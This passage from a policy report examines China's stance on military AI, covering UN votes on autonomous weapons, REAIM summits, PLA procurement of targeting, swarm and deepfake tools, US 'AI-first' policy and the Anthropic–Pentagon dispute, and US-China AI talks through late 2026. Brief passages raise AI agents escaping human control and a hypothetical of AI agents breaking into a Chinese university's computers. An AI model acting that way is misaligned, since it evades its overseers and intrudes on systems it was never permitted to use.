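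The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The experts had spent three years on elements of a possible agreement and can now draft the agreement itself, but Russia or any other party can still prevent it from becoming law.

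Neither JURIST nor ABC News names China among the governments that blocked the stronger mandate. China may have been ready to negotiate a treaty, but Russia's objection alone was enough to block the mandate, so China did not have to reveal what it would have done otherwise. Under the consensus rule, a government risks little by supporting a treaty that another government is certain to block.

### Votes in the General Assembly

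No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on disarmament are not binding. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on them in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. The totals differ slightly because some delegates miss one of the votes.

China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 resolution was mostly a request for the secretary-general to collect countries' views and write a report. Russia's delegate said the country voted against it because it saw the resolution as an attempt to undermine the CCW experts, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York, outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists 15 abstentions that year, including China, India, Israel,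 Türkiye, Ukraine and Poland, and notes that many of these states were investing heavily in military AI.

China's stated position may explain its abstentions. In a statement published in October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". It said countries should first agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what the rules should cover. Given this view, China has good reason to be wary of the General Assembly, where a majority could move ahead without its agreement.

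This explains the 2025 vote less well, because that year's resolution kept the work in China's preferred forum. It asked the CCW parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". China presumably objected to something else, perhaps to negotiating before it considered the definition settled.

China voted for UN resolutions on military AI more broadly. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first in 2024 to collect governments' views and commission a report from the secretary-general. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin call the resulting 2025 report the first of its kind. A second resolution, in 2025, set up three days of informal talks without proposing a ban or requiring governments to start negotiations.

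The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against the one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the American explanation that the text could be a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. Three days of talks fall far short of such a regime, so American diplomats were objecting to where the process might lead, much as China has done on autonomous weapons.

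In 2025 the Assembly also held its first vote on AI in nuclear command systems. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, the only other officially recognised nuclear power, did not vote against it. In a 2024 statement with the United States, China had already accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the resolution covers more systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step whose effect depends on rivals with uneven commitments.

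In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support had grown slightly from 156 in the First Committee's 2025 vote, despite American opposition that year, but the total does not show whether any major military power changed sides.

### The informal talks of June 2026

Shen Jian made his statement at the informal talks the Assembly had set up, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN gathering of this kind on military AI. Governments and outside experts discussed targeting software, decision-support systems and the danger of faster escalation. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command.

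The proposals included a binding ban on AI in targeting, a pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and voluntary exchanges of information. The ban would affect most advanced armies, including those that use AI only to sort images, while exchanging information might not affect any of them. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants agreed that more talks would be useful but on little else. South Korea's ambassador suggested using the following months to work out what the General Assembly could do next.

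China had already taken part in roughly the kind of AI security dialogue Dong requested, held under UN auspices without the United States.

### REAIM

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are held outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started them to bring governments, companies and researchers together. The summits' declarations are not binding, and a country can attend without endorsing them.

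At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China, the United States and about 60 other countries endorsed a "call to action". They agreed that military AI should comply with international law and that people should remain responsible for its use, and they invited countries to develop national strategies. The text contained no ban and did not define autonomous weapons, and a government could sign it without changing anything its armed forces did.

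The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "blueprint for action" with more detail on testing, legal reviews and human involvement. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. China sent a representative but did not sign. One possible reason is a passage calling for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

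This passage may have contributed, but China can't have objected to the whole idea, because two months later it agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may have objected to the word "informing", because a promise about everything critical to informing the decision could cover the software that analyses satellite images and radar data, as well as the leader who orders a launch. China may want to keep that analysis private or automate it.

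In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration on military AI, Reuters reported, and neither China nor the United States was among them. The 35 countries supported clear chains of command, testing, training and risk assessments, and agreed to share information about their national oversight of military AI where consistent with national security.

Seven months later, Dong called for risk assessment and for countries to share experience. The voluntary declaration that China had declined contained much the same ideas and let each country keep its secrets. China had already accepted a text in The Hague that was not written by all countries, which would weaken any objection that only the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and their partners wrote this one.

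### How the three countries voted and signed

The figures for General Assembly resolutions are votes for, against and abstaining in the full Assembly.

| Text | Result | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | Against |
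| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For | Against |
| Assembly on military AI, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | For | For | Against |
| Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Assembly on military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | For | Against | Against |
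| Assembly on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Did not vote against | Against | Against |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| CCW mandate for 2027–2028, November 2026 | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Of the positions in the table, the American one changed most. The United States accepted every listed text that came up in 2023 and 2024, then began voting no in 2025. China did not change its vote on either yearly resolution. By the time Dong spoke, China looked like the more cooperative of the two at the UN, mainly because the United States had changed its position.

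### What China accepts and what it avoids

China accepts texts that set out principles, call for more discussion and let each government decide how to comply, such as the call to action in The Hague and the two resolutions on military AI. It avoids texts that give more detail on what armed forces should do, such as the declarations from Seoul and A Coruña, and resolutions that call for negotiations on autonomous weapons before the parties have agreed on a definition.

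China also cares who writes the rules, but the content of a text seems to matter more. Chinese diplomats prefer the UN to small groups of Western states, and the CCW to the General Assembly, yet China signed in The Hague and voted for both Dutch and South Korean resolutions on military AI. The evidence is limited because there have been only three REAIM summits, and relations between the governments changed over the same period.

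China's abstentions do not show that it opposes a treaty, but they have not helped to bring one about. By abstaining, China keeps the option of joining a treaty later and avoids offending the many developing countries that want one. Russia, by contrast, usually votes no and explains why, as the United States has done since 2025.

The CCW talks in 2027 and 2028 may make this position harder to keep up. China has said it will support negotiating a binding agreement once countries agree on what an autonomous weapon is and what the rules should cover. The experts' report of September 2026 brought countries closer to agreement on both points. If the drafters settle them, China will have to either back a binding text, probably one that covers far more weapons than its five features do, or explain why the conditions are still not mature.

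## Does China's own use of military AI fit the call, and how does the United States compare?

The PLA is trying to use AI in almost everything it does, from translating foreign news to guiding torpedoes. None of its known projects conflicts with Dong's call, because he proposed no limits, but some are harder to reconcile with China's older position that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time. The US armed forces are doing much the same work. They publish more of their rules than the PLA does, but since January 2026 their leaders have put speed first.

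### Intelligentised warfare

PLA theorists divide military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation equips armies with engines and armour, informatisation links them through sensors and networks, and "intelligentisation" (zhinenghua) adds AI. The theorists expect this last stage to lead to "intelligentised warfare". The PLA is working on all three stages at once. In 2024 it was still developing its doctrine for intelligentised warfare, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025).

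The underlying idea is that a modern military is a system, which an attacker can paralyse by destroying the few parts on which the rest depend. PLA writers have discussed one version of this, "multi-domain precision warfare", since 2021. AI would search masses of data for weak points in the enemy's system, and a central command would strike them with whichever ships, aircraft, missiles or hackers were best placed. For example, if software detected that a group of American fighters depended on two tanker aircraft for fuel, a commander could ground the fighters by attacking the tankers.

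Commanders would have to decide quickly, before the tankers moved. The PLA also hopes that decision-support systems will make up for its officers' weaknesses, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hardly any of these officers have fought in a war, and Chinese military media have complained for years about commanders who cannot judge a situation, make a decision or deal with surprises. Software could help such commanders, but anyone who can't judge a situation will also have trouble noticing when the software gets it wrong.

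The doctrine also calls for large numbers of drones. No staff could steer hundreds of them individually while an enemy jammed the radio links, so the drones need more autonomy.

PLA theorists also treat the beliefs and emotions of soldiers, leaders and the public as a separate battlefield, which they call the "cognitive domain". They expect AI to identify a population's worries and produce messages, including fake videos, that make people less willing to fight.

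### What the PLA is buying

The most detailed public evidence comes from requests for proposals, which are notices inviting companies to bid for military work. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, then read many of them.

In several requests, the PLA sought software to recognise submarines by their sound, help torpedoes home in on targets and help missiles distinguish targets from their background. It also wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for programs to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Such programs could shape a leader's view of a crisis long before anyone chose a target.

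The PLA asked for tools both to make deepfakes and to detect them. One request was for a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, which an operator could use to swap faces into videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet. Dong did not define "militarised misuse", but many people would apply the term to deepfake tools like these.

The PLA is also active in the other two fields Dong named, outer space and the deep sea. It asked for algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit and orientation, and for many tools to detect underwater objects. Probasco and colleagues warn that the Chinese word for "target" can simply mean the object a sensor is looking for, so some of the space requests may be for surveillance. The underwater requests fit China's concern about American submarines, and the PLA would presumably describe them as defensive.

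A request shows what the PLA wanted, but the company that won the work may have delivered something worse or nothing. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapon system, and the sample contains no classified documents. "AI-related" also covers virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

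Contracts are better evidence, since they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won at least two. Close to three-quarters of these repeat winners were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. But state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers.

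### Prototypes, training and systems in service

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade did not show whether the machines' software could find a target.

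Some systems are still prototypes. Two Chinese companies flew new combat aircraft for the first time in December 2024, and the Department of Defense expects such aircraft to guide uncrewed ones in combat. It does not expect the new aircraft to be operational until about 2035.

Training comes closer to actual use. The US Department of Defense reports that PLA exercises increasingly include uncrewed systems and lessons about AI from the war in Ukraine. The PLA certainly has armed drones and missiles in service that find their own targets in the last part of their flight. There is much less public evidence of newer AI in combat-ready units, and none of how it would perform in a war, because the PLA has not fought one for decades.

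The Pentagon has intelligence that outside researchers lack, but it also benefits when Congress sees China as a formidable opponent. Still, its report includes Chinese weaknesses, such as being behind in the most advanced chips in 2024 and slow to update military doctrine. Most of the report's information is about 2024, so it may be outdated given how quickly AI changes.

### Commercial models in the PLA

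The PLA also uses models that companies built for civilians. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published a study of how China's military and police use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Reuters reported (Taipei Times, 2025) that PLA affiliates were using and seeking AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. Reuters also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek.

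DeepSeek's models are open, so a PLA unit can use them without the company's help or permission. American developers of open models have the same problem. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

The Department of Defense describes a wider system of conferences, research funds, state laboratories and industrial parks through which the PLA gets help from civilian AI researchers. It notes that this gives the PLA an opportunity to put recent commercial advances into its own systems, but that opportunity doesn't show that the PLA has done so.

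### What PLA writers want from commanders

PLA writers generally want people to stay in command. A 2025 commentary in PLA Daily, for example, argued that AI cannot replace human decision-makers and that people should plan and control while machines carry out the work. Chinese diplomats tell foreigners something similar, but the newspaper's main readers are Chinese soldiers.

Some PLA theorists, by contrast, have described a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to follow. If they are right, an officer who insisted on approving each shot would lose to one who let the machines shoot on their own. The second officer might still supervise and be able to stop an attack, which would satisfy China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, but would have less and less time to do so.

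The Communist Party has its own reason to want human control of military AI. It has always insisted on commanding the army, so it is unlikely to welcome software that might start a fight without orders. But this is a reason for control by the top leadership more than by the officer nearest the target. A general in Beijing could decide whether a drone swarm takes off while nobody checks which trucks it attacks.

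PLA writers also worry about whether the technology works. In a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles published in 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET found that Chinese defence experts saw serious obstacles to military AI, including poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing. The experts also doubted that commanders could trust the systems.

### American policy since January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memo, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), set up seven projects. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units work with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and destroying it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence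 into weapons "in hours not years".

Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". Some tests are probably needlessly slow, but 30 days is little time to learn how a new model behaves under a deadline or in another language, and both can matter a great deal in simulated crises.

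The most quoted line in Hegseth's memo is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not explain whether "alignment" meant AI systems doing what people intend, as it does in AI research, or departments agreeing with one another, as it can in an office. Either way, he was accepting more mistakes in return for speed. The memo does not mention human control of weapons.

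In June President Trump told the military and the security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, two weeks after Dong's speech, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It is due to start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command needs congressional approval, but the officials in charge of the project wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

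Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past. They think the drive for rapid adoption also changes how the department organizes decision-making authority.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States also has a published rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last rewrote it in 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

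The directive therefore covers the loitering munition that hunts for radars. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before troops received it. The US military could use it if those officials were satisfied with its testing and legality. China's proposed ban would not cover the munition.

The directive is weaker than it may sound. It bans no weapon and does not define "appropriate". Some defensive systems need no senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons have passed review.

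The directive's definitions were evidently still in use in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them. Hegseth's January memo could still lead to changes, because he ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with it.

### American operations and the dispute with Anthropic

The US military has used AI in combat and discussed it publicly. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said people checked the software's suggestions. The command had also tested a program that recommended the order of attack and the weapons to use, and found it often did worse than people.

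In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the same command, said that his forces used AI tools to sort through large amounts of data and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He was describing a decision-support system, but neither he nor Moore said how often the software was wrong or how long people spent checking its output.

The Pentagon depends on commercial models too. In December 2025 it introduced GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to Google's Gemini models, and said it would add Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Hegseth's strategy aims to reach all three million military and civilian personnel.

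The strategy also led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that companies could not forbid legal uses. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not rule them out forever.

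Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military operates within the law. They have a point, since a commander could hardly ask a supplier's permission during a battle. But Anthropic was also entitled to refuse to sell its product for work it thought the product could not do safely. If the Pentagon really had no plans for either use, the exceptions would have made little difference at first, though they might have limited it later.

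On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections. Anthropic sued in March, and in the following weeks two courts issued different provisional rulings on whether the government's measures could stay in force.

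The Chinese defence ministry warned of "technological runaway" in March, soon after the dispute became public, and the dispute illustrated that warning very well. But the dispute also showed that an American company could publicly refuse the military and sue the government. No Chinese AI company is known to have done anything similar, and one that tried would take a much greater risk.

### Is the call meant to slow a rival?

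Dong's call could be an attempt to slow the United States down while the PLA catches up. That week, Beijing itself treated American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

China would have a motive, since a country that is behind in advanced chips gains if the leading country pauses. The same rules might also restrain the United States more than China. American officials face courts, opposition politicians and newspapers that can expose a broken promise, while the PLA answers only to the party. If both militaries promised never to let software choose human targets, outsiders would be much more likely to learn of an American violation.

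China's record gives further grounds for suspicion. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons leaves out nearly everything it is known to be developing, and it has not published a military rule comparable to Directive 3000.09. The gap is visible even in a sympathetic Chinese account by the scholar Qi Haotian, who compares the two countries' efforts at restraint in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. For the United States, Qi cites the directive and a political declaration on responsible military AI, while the Chinese examples are positions taken in international forums, an initiative and a position paper, all addressed to other countries. The PLA may well have internal rules on AI weapons, but foreigners cannot judge them without seeing them.

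China's record in outer space is an uncomfortable precedent for its call on AI. Chinese officials say they oppose an arms race in space, but China has shown that it can destroy a satellite in orbit, and the PLA has since asked companies for tools to track satellites more precisely.

However, a government can build a weapon and still want limits on it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences and freeze the number of their missile launchers while both were developing better missiles. A country that disarms first has less to offer in negotiations. But the Soviet Union also signed the treaty banning biological weapons that year, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Nobody could have predicted which agreement it would break just from knowing that it had both kinds of weapon.

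If an arms programme proved that a country's calls for restraint were insincere, it would discredit American calls as well. The United States sponsored a declaration on the responsible use of military AI in 2023, and three years later its defence secretary told the military that "speed wins". Qi writes that neither country is willing to look weak, and that they could "win the race but lose security". Qi also concedes that both want to change the military balance in their favour, so neither is arming only out of fear.

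The doubts in PLA journals are some of the better evidence that Chinese concern is real, because the contributors write in Chinese for colleagues and have little reason to put on a show for foreign diplomats. These doubts show that people in the PLA know AI systems can fail, but not that anyone senior would accept fewer of them. An engineer who complains about bad data may simply want better data and more AI.

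Dong's speech was also poorly suited to slowing other countries down, since he did not ask for a pause or a limit. American policy kept speeding up after he spoke. A more plausible criticism is that the call was publicity, because China could look responsible in front of a large foreign audience without giving up any drones.

Chinese leaders probably have mixed motives. They can fear accidents and American AI while also wanting credit for proposing talks. Fear of a rival's weapons is a selfish reason to want limits, but it can be sincere, and most arms control has probably depended on it. Probasco and colleagues are wary of the PLA and warn against relaxing chip controls, but they still recommend discussing the responsible use of decision-support systems with China. They doubt that the two governments would make binding commitments.

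### What would help to decide

An action that restricts China's own freedom of action would be more useful evidence of whether it is sincere. More speeches or another parade would not settle the question, because an insincere government would be likely to do the same.

One example would be a published Central Military Commission regulation requiring every armed drone to return or disarm itself when it loses its radio link. This would apply China's stated position on suspending weapons to the PLA, and foreigners could point out any new drone that broke the rule. China could also support a treaty restricting a weapon it already makes.

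Researchers could run a test that does not depend on diplomacy by checking how often PLA procurement notices require a manual override, records of what the software decided, or proof that a system fails safely. The PLA writes these notices for companies, so it has little reason to include such requirements for show. If orders for swarm software regularly included them, that would be good evidence that the PLA takes loss of control seriously. Their absence would be weaker evidence that it does not, since the requirements might be in classified documents.

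The PLA's behaviour in the next quarrel with Washington would also help show whether Beijing values talks on AI for safety. According to the Department of Defense, China has often cancelled military talks to punish the United States, and in November 2024 the PLA refused a meeting with the defence secretary. If China kept the AI talks going after, say, a large American arms sale to Taiwan, that would suggest it does value them for safety, but if they were among the first talks it cancelled, the sceptics would have a better case.

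## What have China and the United States agreed about AI?

By early December 2026 the Chinese and American governments had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had agreed much less about military AI. The only specific bilateral commitment that both have published is one sentence from 2024 about nuclear weapons. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has described a much broader understanding reached in November 2026, but the Chinese government has not confirmed it.

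### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held one meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department sent specialists in technology policy. Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of relations with North America, led China's delegation. The choice of delegates suggests that the Americans had come to discuss the technology, while the Chinese had come to discuss relations between the two countries.

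Each government then published its own account. The Americans said they had compared approaches to AI safety and raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected firmly to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi got further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the White House's account. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, a general principle that China had been repeating for years.

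The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles, a program puts the probability of a real attack at 97%, and another program recommends launching before the missiles land. The president has ten minutes to decide and orders the launch. Both governments could say that a human had controlled the decision, even if the warning was false and nobody had time to question it. Biden and Xi did not mention early-warning or decision-support systems, where militaries are more likely to use AI.

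The Biden administration had already made a broader promise on its own in its 2022 nuclear policy review: to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence has no such wording, though the REAIM blueprint, which China had declined to sign two months earlier, does.

The two leaders also did not define "human control" or extend the commitment to conventional weapons. A conventional missile that picked its own target could hit a nuclear command post without breaking the commitment.

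They also did not agree on any way to verify the promise. Each country would have to let the other's inspectors examine the software in its nuclear command system. Neither military would allow this, because an inspector who learned how the system worked might also learn how to disable it.

The commitment probably required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision. It was still a small achievement, because China had suspended its arms control talks with the United States only four months earlier and rarely accepts joint language about its nuclear forces. An officer in either country who opposes automating a launch can now point to the head of state's promise.

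### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The two governments agreed there to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) begins with the leaders' wider political agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have used repeatedly since.

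Fudan University (2026) welcomed the summit for making dialogue on AI more pragmatic. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, specialists were more doubtful about the new channels. The leaders evidently left the details open, because four months later American officials were still proposing how the dialogue should work.

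In July, former US officials argued that AI safety talks would serve American interests by giving Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, Chow reports. This may well be true and could help persuade American sceptics, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say as little as possible at the talks.

### Washington, September 2026

The new talks began the weekend after Dong's speech, before Xi left for the United States. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade negotiations at the offices of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Bessent also hoped for a common view of the main dangers,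 such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Geneva meeting did not count because diplomats held it under a different arrangement.

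Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. Under that item, the two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

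The White House announced almost the same thing under a different name. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, it called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry kept writing "AI". The difference matters little if both governments mean the same technology, but it shows that two governments can leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they agreed.

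Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. For example, an American company might discover that its AI agents had broken into a Chinese university's computers and left within an hour without damaging anything. The published terms don't make clear whether Washington should report this, how quickly, or whether it would have to name the company.

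Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story). Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development.

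The result still overlaps with what Dong asked for, because within ten days of his speech China agreed to exchange views on risk with the United States, whose AI it worries about most. But the two governments did not agree to write any rules, and they did not say that the dialogue would cover armed forces.

### Who runs the dialogue, and does it cover military AI?

Neither government named a head of the dialogue when announcing it. In practice, Bessent has spoken for the American side, and He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, was his counterpart in September. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

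Using the trade negotiators has a clear advantage, because they meet repeatedly. The September round was their eighth, whereas the diplomats' AI talks in Geneva had only one round. The drawback is that the trade negotiators do not command any forces. If a PLA drone malfunctioned near an American ship, He Lifeng would first have to ask the PLA what had happened, and it might choose not to tell him.

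The phrase "risks and benefits related to AI" is broad enough to include military AI, but nothing in the September announcements requires either side to discuss it. The Americans' original proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. This would cover an AI-driven attack on a power grid, whoever was behind it, but not necessarily a fault in a weapon.

The November plans reported by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also concern advanced models. The two sides would discuss how to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents to report, how fast and in how much detail, and consider how to let more countries be heard. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that both sides had left specific problems for November because they had very little time in September.

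The account also called for some consequence when a government fails to report an incident. This is more demanding than anything China or the United States has announced. It is hard to see what the consequence would be, since the country that hid the incident would have to accept it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying the work had already begun, on Trump's orders. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the two countries would keep competing.

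Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their "strategic stability" relationship, but Xinhua did not say whether AI would be in it. According to Xinhua's fuller Chinese report, Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. On the same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

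It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. On 24 November, the caption to Abiri's column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026) still listed the next session as set for that month, and neither government is known to have announced one by early December. Bessent and He Lifeng were both in Shenzhen, so they may have talked about AI there without calling it a session. The September meeting in New York is therefore the only one that either government has publicly counted as part of the new dialogue.

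A day after the leaders met, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

If Bessent is right, the two countries have gone well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But in one interview he described the agreement in three ways, with different meanings. He first said it covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

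These versions would restrict the loitering munition that hunts for radars very differently. If every military decision requires a human, an officer might have to approve each radar that the munition attacks. If only the launch of a major operation requires one, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of munitions to choose their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who reads a list of strikes after the software has approved them is involved in some sense.

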